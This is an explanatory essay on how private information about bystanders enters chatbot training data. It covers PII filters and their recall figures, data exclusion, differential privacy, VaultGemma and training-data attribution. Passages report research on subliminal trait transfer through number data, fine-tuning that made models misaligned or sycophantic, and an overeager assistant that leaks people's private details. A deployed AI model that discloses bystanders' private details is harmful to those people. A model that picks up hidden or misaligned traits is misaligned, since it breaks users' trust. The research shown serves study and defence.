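A filter that removes a person's messages can leave the same private information in other people's words. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) gives the example of Alice telling Bob about her divorce. If a filter deletes Alice's messages, Bob's question about custody of her children still reveals the divorce. If the filter deletes the whole conversation, the information remains in another chat, where Bob tells Charlie.

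Bystanders' words are hard to find automatically. *Trust No Bot* found that GPT-4 was unreliable at labeling quoted messages. Most filters therefore look for identifying details, which are easier to recognize.

### How a detector finds a name

The simplest detectors use pattern rules. An email address is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain, so a short rule can find most of them. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, uses ready-made recognizers for formatted details such as credit card numbers and a separate language-processing model for names, which have no fixed format, as Uppala (2026) describes in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*.

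Rules also fail when people write a detail in an unexpected way. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone writing that the first two digits of a social security number are "two two".

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a more flexible detector that anyone can download and run on a laptop. According to the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), it began as a model that generated text. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels every token, and trained the model on public and synthetic texts with the personal details marked. Privacy Filter uses the text on both sides of a token to label it, whereas a chatbot predicts each token only from the text before it.

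It has eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, one each for the beginning, inside and end of a detail, and one for a detail that is a single token long. With one more label for ordinary text, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. If every word in the manager's remark were one token, "Elena" would get the label for the beginning of a name, "Marsh" the label for the end of one, and "Leo" the label for a single-token name.

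The software then compares whole sequences of labels and chooses the most plausible valid one, which prevents errors such as labeling the end of a name without labeling its start. Its settings let a developer trade recall (the share of personal details that the filter finds) against precision (the share of what it masks that is personal). A developer worried about leaks can make the filter quicker to start masking and slower to stop, but it will then mask more ordinary text too.

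None of the eight categories covers health, opinions or conduct. OpenAI trained the filter to focus on identifiers and often to keep context that isn't closely tied to a person. *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter* includes an example work email in which the filter masks both people's names, an email address, a phone number and a file number, but leaves the discussion of a product launch. It also masks the launch date, although the model card defines the date category as dates that identify a private person. The mistake is harmless here, but a model trained on many emails masked this way would have less to learn from.

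OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version of the filter in its own "privacy-preserving workflows". It lists preparing text for model training as an intended use, but doesn't say whether it runs customers' chats through the filter before training.

### What gets past the filter

OpenAI's main test of the filter used PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in six languages. The filter found 98.0% of the tokens that belonged to personal details, and 94.0% of the tokens it masked were personal. These scores are good, but chat collections are so large that many personal details could still get through. A filter that found 98% of ten million names would miss 200,000.

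A name that appears many times is more likely to get past the filter at least once. If a name appears ten times in an email thread and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one copy survives is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. But misses probably aren't independent. A filter that fails to recognize an unusual name is likely to miss it every time, so the 200,000 misses would fall mostly on people whose names the filter handles badly. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials. An uncommon name also makes its owner easier to identify.

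The filter depends heavily on nearby clues. OpenAI tested it on short synthetic English texts in which words such as "my home landline number" came before the detail, came after it or were missing. The table shows its recall:

| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
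| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

A bare phone number at the bottom of a pasted email is more like the cases in the last column than those in the first. Recall was 67.4% for numbers spelled out as words, which can happen when software transcribes speech. Recall also fell when the text explained a detail long before giving it. In one such test, the writer says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later.

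Uppala ran an independent evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages. On PII-Masking-300k, the filter's recall was 84.9%, well below OpenAI's 98.0%. Much of the gap probably comes from how each counted. OpenAI counted tokens and left out types of detail that the filter doesn't cover, whereas Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly where it began and ended. A half-masked name would count as a miss for Uppala but as a partial success for OpenAI. Recall was between 70% and 84% on most of the other personal-information datasets for which Uppala reports it, but only 49% on English financial documents.

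The results for other languages are harder to interpret. On OpenAI's own synthetic texts, recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese, with 85.6% in Arabic and 89.0% in Russian. Uppala tested names in a dataset of encyclopedia-like text and reported F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. The filter scored 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many people named in such text are presumably public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone, so even the English score probably understates the filter's performance. But that problem affects every language in the test, so the near-zero scores suggest the filter is weak in at least some languages.

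SPY, one of the test sets, shows how easily research on personal information can overlook bystanders. It consists of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions and, according to OpenAI, labels only the personal details of the person asking. If a man asks about his sister's illness and the filter masks her name, the test counts this as an error. OpenAI nevertheless uses SPY to show how well the filter adapts. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples raised precision from 41.4% to 96.3%. Some of that improvement must have come from the filter learning to leave other people's details unmasked.

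Privacy Filter still beat Presidio on every dataset of personal information in Uppala's English comparison, including PII-Masking-300k, where it scored 0.855 to Presidio's 0.431. A developer could do better with its own labelled data, as an older model overtook Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k after fine-tuning on about 500 labelled examples. But to label real chats, somebody would have to read people's private messages.

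### Leaving out whole sources

A developer can avoid detection errors by excluding material according to how it reached the chatbot. Leaving everything from connected mailboxes out of training also leaves out the names, diagnoses and opinions in those emails, whatever language they are in.

Several developers now do some version of this:

- Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services, including from chats that users rate with the thumbs buttons.
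- OpenAI doesn't train its general models on data that ChatGPT gets directly from connected Google apps, even if the user has left the training setting on. For other connections, OpenAI says only that some have extra restrictions that can keep their content out.
- Mistral, a French developer, promises in *Do you use my Connectors data for training?* never to train on data that its chatbot fetches from connected services, on free plans as well as paid ones.
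- Google doesn't train generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox, according to *About personalization with Connected Apps*. But it does train on Gemini activity, which includes data from connected apps, if the user's Keep Activity setting is on.

Uploaded files are another possible exclusion, which Microsoft applied at the time of the 2025 Stanford study.

These rules cover only what the chatbot fetches itself, not text that a user pastes in. The colleague can put the woman's email into the training data by pasting it into the chat, without knowing that pasting it makes a difference.

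Developers could extend the exclusion to pasted text by storing marks that show where each paste begins and ends, like those Claude Code now adds to longer pastes. This would also exclude pasted drafts and code that users wrote themselves, which may be some of the most useful training data. It would miss anything a user retyped or described from memory.

A chatbot's replies can repeat a bystander's information even after the original text is filtered out. Suppose Claude fetches the woman's email and summarizes it. Anthropic excludes the raw email, but the summary presumably remains eligible for training. If the developer trains on the summary without the email, the model can no longer copy the surgery from its input, so it can predict that detail reliably only by memorizing it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found little memorization early in training when the source file was in the prompt,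 and removing the source could take away that protection. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a developer could avoid the problem by also excluding any reply that drew on the removed text.

### Traits that no filter can see

Even text with nothing objectionable in it can change a model's behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect as follows:

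1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

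In one version, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Because the training data were numbers, a search for the word "wolf" would have found nothing to remove.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The student picked up the trait only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot gets before the user's first message. The student in the example mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, compared with 12.9% with no system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

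The title of Nief and colleagues' paper slightly overstates their findings, though, because they studied only models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

A model wrote the numbers, and a closely related model trained on them. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally didn't pass between unrelated models. This is the more important limit for bystanders because people write emails, so the research gives no reason to think that a masked email carries hidden traces of its author's personality.

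Hidden traits are more of a concern in the chatbot's replies, because a developer may train its next model on replies written by a close relative of that model. The teacher model got its preference for wolves from its prompt, and a pasted email would also be in the prompt. But the teacher had the same instruction for all 10,000 answers, whereas pasted emails vary from chat to chat, so any hidden traces they left in the replies would probably cancel out. The replies could more plausibly carry a trait that the chatbot shows in every conversation, such as siding with users. Scoring examples by the patterns they activate inside a model might detect more than searching their wording, but a developer should also test the finished model for the traits it meant to remove.

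### Limiting what one record can do

Differential privacy takes a different approach. The developer doesn't try to recognize private information. It limits how much any one unit of data, such as one user's records, can change the trained model. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

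- $D$ and $D'$ are two training datasets that are identical except for one unit.
- $M$ is the training process, which includes some randomness, and $M(D)$ is the model it produces from $D$.
- $S$ is any set of possible models, for example all those that would reveal the surgery when someone asks about Elena Marsh.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. The number $e$ is about 2.718, so at $\varepsilon=1$ one unit can multiply a probability by at most about 2.7. Smaller values protect better.
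- $\delta$ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose training without the colleague's chats has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that reveals the surgery, perhaps by a lucky guess. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, adding his chats can raise that chance to at most 0.27%. This limit holds whatever the chats contain and however cleverly someone questions the model.

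Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how training adjusts the weights. For each example, the training program calculates the gradient, the list of adjustments that would reduce the model's loss on that example. It shrinks any gradient $g$ that is longer than a limit $C$:

$$g\leftarrow\frac{g}{\max(1,\lVert g\rVert/C)}$$

The program then adds up the shrunken gradients in the batch, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and adjusts the weights. An unusual email that mentions a rare disease would normally produce a large gradient. Here the limit caps the size of that gradient, and the noise helps to hide its effect on the weights.

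Ponomareva and colleagues describe values of $\varepsilon$ below 10 as reasonable and values below 1 as strong. At $\varepsilon=10$, the formula allows one unit to multiply a probability by about 22,000, but this is the worst case, in which an attacker may know everything else in the training data. Actual leakage is usually lower, and developers can measure it by attacking their own models.

### Five accounts, one bystander

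How well a differential privacy guarantee protects someone depends on the unit of data it covers. If the unit is a single message, someone who repeats a secret in twenty messages gets much weaker protection. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) therefore used each user's entire history as the unit for models trained on what people type.

A per-user guarantee also protects a bystander who appears in only one user's chats. The colleague's whole record, including the woman's email, counts as one unit, so she gets the same $\varepsilon$ as he does. Her protection is weaker if other users write about her too. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of several relatives who each discuss the same family member's medical condition.

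To see how much worse, imagine removing the five accounts that mention her one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) works through the case of two people, where the factors multiply to $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With five accounts the limit is $e^{5\varepsilon}$, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ for each user gives her only $\varepsilon=5$. The table shows how quickly this grows, again starting from a 0.1% chance and ignoring $\delta$, which also grows:

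| Accounts that mention her | Her effective $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of revealing the surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 | No useful limit |

The woman can't reduce her risk by chatting less, as a user can, because she doesn't control how many people mention her. A secret also doesn't become less private when more people know it. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for over a year before publishing.

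In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) designed a guarantee that covers more of the people in each example. They assign every email to its sender and all its recipients, so an email from Alice to Bob about his recovery from surgery counts as his data as well as hers. Before training, their algorithm selects emails so that each person appears in no more than a fixed number of them. In an example with five emails among four people and a limit of two emails per person, it keeps three emails. The finished model would then be nearly the same even if every email Bob sent or received had contained completely different text.

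The developer loses some data this way, and the selection favours messages with fewer people on them. It also requires reliable records of who sent and received each message. Ganesh and colleagues assume that these exist, which is reasonable for a mail server, but a pasted email may have lost its header, and a transcript may identify people only as "Speaker 2". The woman's son neither sends nor receives any of the emails, so his protection depends on the protection other people get. If every email about his operation went to or from his mother, her guarantee covers the news about him. But if her colleagues also discuss it in emails she isn't on, the factors multiply as they did with the five accounts.

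To give a bystander a separate privacy guarantee, the developer would have to identify everyone each chat is about and recognize the same person across accounts. Ponomareva and colleagues say that real datasets almost never have labels that good. Creating them would mean building an index of people who never used the chatbot, which is itself a privacy risk. Even a guarantee for users requires knowing which chats came from the same person. Anthropic separates chats from users' IDs before using them, so a developer that does the same would need to group each user's chats first or keep another code that links them.

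### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it said was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

The guarantee's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. At $\varepsilon=2$, one sequence can multiply a probability by at most about 7.4. But some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. By the same arithmetic as for the five accounts, a short document with seven copies would have an effective $\varepsilon$ of 14 and a limit of about 1.2 million. Most of the sources repeated documents fewer than three times.

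In an announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact if many sequences contain information about it. They add that guarantees per user would be better when it is clear which data belongs to which user, as it is for chats.

The researchers also tested for memorization. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had produced some. A model could pass this test, or others like it, and still have memorized a short personal detail.

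The protection made VaultGemma much less accurate. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for a similar Gemma model trained normally. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 39.1%, compared with 61.0% for the other model. Google compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

A developer that only wants to protect chats could pretrain a model normally and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on the chats, after the model has gained most of its abilities. Google has been promoting this use. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha demonstrated private fine-tuning of Gemma models with the software behind VaultGemma. The guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model had memorized in pretraining could still leak.

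A developer could also replace the chats by fine-tuning a model on them with differential privacy, having that model write synthetic conversations, and training its chatbot on those. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that no use of the synthetic text can weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the original chats. Human reviewers could then read and label invented emails instead of the woman's. But the choice of privacy unit would matter just as much as before, and a secret that appeared in enough accounts could reappear in the synthetic text.

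### What many people have in common

By design, differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning what many people have in common. Suppose the training data includes messages from 100,000 managers, and 60,000 of them treat a sick child as an excuse. Removing one of those 60,000 lowers the share from 60% to 59.9996%. A model can learn the attitude while barely depending on any single manager, so even a very strong privacy guarantee permits it.

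The same is true of habits of disclosure, which a model can learn without memorizing details about anyone. A chatbot trained under a perfect guarantee would have learned nothing about the woman, but it might still tell her team about the surgery when given her email.

This is often a benefit. Models learn grammar this way, and they can learn how people apologize or comfort a worried parent without keeping anybody's particular apology. But it also means a developer who objects to a common attitude can't remove it by masking names or adding noise. The developer has to change the examples, such as by leaving out replies that adopt the manager's view of parents or by adding discreet replies to emails like the woman's. Adding good examples worked in Bakman and colleagues' experiments on privacy advice.

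## Tracing a passage to its speaker and a behaviour to its data

Filters and privacy guarantees help only if the developer applies them in time. Suppose the developer didn't, and the woman later notices that her team's chatbot mentions people's medical problems whenever it writes a note about an absence. She suspects it learned this partly from the chat where her colleague pasted her email.

A third party who wants redress for what a model does has to prove that the words in the chat are hers and that they changed the model. Proving the first takes speaker attribution, which means working out who wrote or said a passage. Proving the second takes training-data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. Otherwise, the developer can answer that the words belong to somebody else or that the model would have behaved the same way without them.

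### Who is speaking in a recording

Software that separates the speakers in a recording usually finds the speech, cuts it into short pieces, converts the voice in each piece into a list of numbers, and groups the pieces with similar lists. This produces a transcript with labels such as "Speaker 2". To attach a name, the software needs more information, such as the meeting app's log of whose microphone was active or a stored voiceprint.

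Engineers call this task diarization and usually measure it with the diarization error rate:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{missed speech}+\text{noise labelled as speech}+\text{speech given to the wrong person}}{\text{total speech}}$$

Suppose a meeting contains 50 minutes of speech. If the software misses 2 minutes, labels 1 minute of noise as speech and gives 3 minutes to the wrong person, the error rate is 6/50, or 12%. The rate depends heavily on the recording. The task is much easier with separate microphones, and hard when people talk over each other around one laptop.

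The overall error rate can also be low even when the software misattributes everything one person says. If the woman speaks for only 2 of the 50 minutes and the software attributes all her words to her manager, this adds just 4 percentage points to the error rate.

### A forwarded email with no quotation marks

Email programs normally mark quoted text with a symbol at the start of each line, or with a header that names the sender and the date. Simple rules can find these marks, but they often disappear when someone copies the text into a chat box. Suppose the woman emails her manager, he adds a line and forwards her email to the colleague, and the colleague pastes everything into a chatbot:

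> Can you cover Thursday? I already told her no. Leo's operation is that morning and I can't move it. I did ask for leave last month. Keep it short and kind.

The manager wrote the first two sentences and the woman wrote the next two, so "I" switches from one person to the other with nothing marking the change. The last sentence could be the colleague's instruction to the chatbot or the manager's instruction to the colleague. Software that treats the pasted text as one author's work might infer that the manager's son is having an operation.

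*Trust No Bot* and the editing experiment by Panthi and colleagues showed that language models make mistakes even on simpler versions of this task, such as recognizing quoted messages or keeping a user's own remark out of a pasted passage.

Authorship analysis can offer clues to who wrote a passage by comparing its punctuation, spelling, frequency of common words and other habits with samples of each candidate's writing. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used words like "upon" to attribute disputed essays in *The Federalist* to James Madison instead of Alexander Hamilton. They had long essays and two main candidates, but a pasted email may be only fifty words long, and some of its author's habits will be gone if a chatbot polished it.

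Attribution also becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. A method that wrongly matches one author in a thousand would rarely confuse the three people in an email thread. If a developer used it to compare the same passage with a million possible authors, it would produce about 1,000 false matches.

The woman may not need any of these methods to trace her own email. She has the original in her sent folder, and the developer could search its stored chats for the same sentences. Proving that she said something in a meeting would be harder, because she probably has no copy to compare.

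### Identifying people in order to protect them

To protect every bystander in advance, without waiting for them to send in copies, a developer would need voiceprints or writing samples from people who have never used its product. It would have to keep these records to recognize the same person in other users' chats. The plaintiffs suing Otter object to this kind of voiceprint collection.

But much of the protection doesn't require knowing bystanders' names. To leave their speech out of training, the developer only needs to know which passages are not the user's. It could ask the user for a voice sample, compare each speaker with it, and discard everything that doesn't match. The software would still have to analyze everyone's voice briefly, which some people might reasonably object to, but the developer wouldn't need to store the results. A bystander could provide a voice sample if she later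 makes a claim.

### Estimating what one example did

The obvious way to find out whether the woman's email changed the model is to train the model again without it and compare. Doing this for every record in a large dataset would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from a model that has already been trained. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of one example as

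$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

- $z$ is a training example, such as the chat with the woman's email.
- $z'$ is the behaviour under investigation, such as a note that mentions somebody's surgery.
- $L$ is the model's loss, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a table that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for how firmly the rest of the data holds each weight in place.
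- The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that multiplying everything together gives a single number.

Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would change if the developer removed $z$ and retrained. A positive score means the loss would rise, so $z$ made the behaviour more likely.

A toy model with a single weight, $\theta$, shows how this works. Suppose $\theta$ is the amount of personal detail in every note the model writes, on a scale from 0 to 10. The loss on an example with detail $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-y)^2$, so its gradient is $\theta-y$. Five example notes have detail levels of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. Training sets $\theta$ to their average, 3, and $H$ is 1.

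Now take a discreet note with a detail of 1 as $z'$. The model's loss on it is 2 and the gradient is 2. For the most revealing example, with a detail of 7, the gradient is −4. Its influence is 2 × 1 × (−4) = −8, and dividing by five predicts a change of −1.6. If we actually remove that example, the average falls to 2 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.5, a change of −1.5. The table repeats this for the other examples:

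| Detail in the removed example | Predicted change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| 2 (either one) | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1.60 | −1.50 |

The predictions rank the examples correctly but only approximate the size of each example's effect, because the formula is exact only for very small changes and removing one of five examples is a large change.

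The formula is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a point of minimum loss, but developers usually stop before that. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations such as K-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately.

### Gradient similarity and persona vectors

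Gradient-similarity methods leave out the Hessian and test whether training on an example would push the weights in the same direction as training on the behaviour. This takes much less compute, but it doesn't account for how the rest of the data constrains the weights.

Both kinds of score can overlook text that a model already knows well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that a token's gradient under the usual loss is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If training raises the probability of the son's name from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor becomes fifty times smaller. A tracing method could therefore give the email a low score because the model has learned it. The researchers remove the factor and score each document by its few most relevant tokens, so that the rest of the text doesn't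 mask their effect.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a character trait instead of a particular output. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example with it:

$$\text{score}=v^{\top}\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right]$$

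Here $v$ is the persona vector, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the reply in the training data and $y'$ the model's own reply. The function $a$ gives the model's activations for a prompt and reply. If the training reply lies further along the sycophantic direction than the model's own reply, the score is positive, and training on that reply should make the model more sycophantic.

Kowal and colleagues show that this score roughly approximates an influence function that measures influence on a trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 142 seconds with the persona vector, and 57 seconds with a simpler version that skips the model's own reply. Because these scores need only the starting model, a developer could use them to screen stored chats before training.

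### How well the scores predict retraining

The most accurate predictions come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which calculates how a small change in the weight of each training example would carry through the entire training run, rather than approximating the Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B and retrained the model each time. MAGIC's predictions of the retrained model's loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

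According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), MAGIC needs to work back through the whole training run for each output under investigation to reach this accuracy, which takes an amount of computation comparable to training. Each calculation covers every training example at once, so many bystanders who complained about the same output could share it. The researchers propose ways to study many outputs with fewer calculations, but the language model they tested had only 92 million parameters.

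Ilyas and Engstrom also fix every random choice in training, such as the order of the examples, so their predictions are about one specific model. That suits the woman's case, since a particular model wrote the notes. Other methods predict what would happen on average if the developer trained again. The difference can be large. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found that the same example could get a high score when it came early in an image classifier's training and a much lower one when it came later. They propose measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish many models trained with it from many trained without it.

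Cheaper scores do carry useful information about groups of examples. For *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a separate set of questions were then harmful or otherwise misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained 12 times for each:

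| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The scores were clearly informative, and they worked better than a filter that rated how harmful each example looked. But even the 1,180 highest-scoring examples accounted for only about five percentage points. The scores also worked less well when they came from a model other than the one being retrained.

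Persona vectors have a similar record. In experiments by Kowal and colleagues, they often worked about as well as influence functions when the training data resembled the trait, as with malicious opinions, but became unreliable when the connection was less obvious, as with maths solutions that contained mistakes. On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, the simplest version did best. A model trained on the 5% of examples that this version rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for "evil" replies instead of 2.3.

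Facts are hard to trace to the training data they came from. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that depended on those sentences, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained both halves, and many of the others mentioned only one. The researchers warn that such mistakes could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

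Tracing is also harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. TRAK, an established tracing method, found about 90% of the relevant documents when a fact had one source, but under 10% when it had 50. Correcting the gradients used for scoring helped a great deal. On another set of facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% when the ranking used the corrected gradients. Keyword search also did well in their main tests, so a developer tracing a distinctive name or diagnosis should probably start with it.

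A high score for a human-written text doesn't show that the text alone could have produced the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced internal patterns behind harmful behaviour to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and replies that a language model wrote from the same material did. In a saved chat, the chatbot's reply may likewise matter more than the email it answers.

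The choice of method can also be abused. In three of the four datasets that Kowal and colleagues used, scores from ordinary influence functions and from their own gradient-based method correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer could do this as easily as a claimant, so the two sides should agree on a method before they see its results.

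### The conversations behind privacy collapse

In the Privacy Collapse study, models became less discreet after training on sympathetic conversations. Goel and colleagues then tried to find the conversations responsible, using a method much like persona vectors. They had already calculated a direction pointing from leaky responses towards discreet ones. They scored each training conversation by its projection on that direction:

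$$s_i=h_i^{\top}v_{\text{privacy}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of internal numbers the model produces for conversation $i$, and $v_{\text{privacy}}$ is the direction towards discretion. A strongly negative score means the conversation pushes the model towards leaking.

The worst example Goel and colleagues published, at −4.4, is a short exchange in which someone describes feeling claustrophobic on a crowded train and the other speaker sympathizes. It contains no name, address or number, so a PII filter would leave it unchanged. An exchange about icons on an Apple Watch scored only −0.7. The researchers conclude that conversations are riskiest when people talk at length about their feelings and experiences and get an empathetic response, while detached, practical exchanges are safer even if they contain personal facts.

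The evidence for that pattern is thin because it comes from reading the most extreme examples, not from counting identifiers or emotional phrases across the dataset. One of the worst examples, at −4.1, is a customer's complaint about misdelivered parcels, which contains a first name and a clue to where the house is. The experiments with added user profiles suggested that personal details may also do some harm, so a PII filter could still help.

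The researchers next removed the 10% of conversations with the lowest scores and retrained the models. This reduced the drop in accuracy on PrivacyLens by roughly two-fifths, from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Goel and colleagues don't report what happens after removing a random tenth, which would show how much of the improvement came from the scores. Computing the scores required access to a model's internal numbers, which OpenAI doesn't provide for its GPT models, so they presumably came from Llama-3-8B, the model Goel and colleagues had examined layer by layer. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that scores from GPT-4o-mini itself might have worked better.

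For the overeager office assistant, mixing in examples from the assistant that asks first also helped, and it helped more as their share grew:

| Share of overeager examples | Drop in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.1% |
| 90% | 92.6% |
| 75% | 82.0% |
| 50% | 65.0% |

A developer can use either method without deciding who is to blame, because it only has to find changes to the data that improve the model. The woman, however, has to connect the model's behaviour to one particular record, which the filtering experiment shows is difficult. Even after the researchers removed the 300 lowest-scoring conversations, more than half of the damage remained, spread over the other 2,700.

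### When no single record is the source

If the toy model's training data contained a million copies of each of the five notes, the average would still be 3 and the model would behave exactly as before. Removing one copy of the most revealing note would change the loss by −0.0000016, while removing all million would change it by −1.5. Together, those million notes cause most of the problem, but no single writer's note makes a noticeable difference.

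Real training data is also redundant, in that some examples have the same effect as others. In the bad-advice experiment, a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset, so nearly any individual example could have been left out without changing the result. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy, where only removing an entire group has a measurable effect. The shift towards neutrality in *Value Drifts* may be another example. Bhatia and colleagues could link it to WildChat as a whole, but nothing suggests that it came from any one conversation.

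Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. If the woman claims that her email taught the chatbot to reveal medical news, the chatbot would almost certainly have learned to do this without her email. The developer could therefore defeat every individual claim about the behaviour, even if it were responsible for the behaviour as a whole. If the developer had trained the model with a strong privacy guarantee for each user, that guarantee would also limit how much her colleague's chats could have changed the model.

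Her position is much better if the model reveals something that only her email contained. If a stranger asks about her and learns the date of her son's operation, that detail has very few possible sources, and a keyword search of the training data might show whether it came from her email. She could also complain about the use of her words instead of their effect, as the plaintiffs in the Otter case did. That claim would depend on the developer's records of what it trained on, not on an influence score.

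When a model has learned a habit from many people, a group of bystanders, unlike one person, could ask how the model would behave if the developer had left out all of their words. The developer could find out by retraining the model without those words, if the effect is larger than the random variation between training runs. But the developer would first have to find the whole group's words, including sentences in forwarded emails that nobody marked as quotations.
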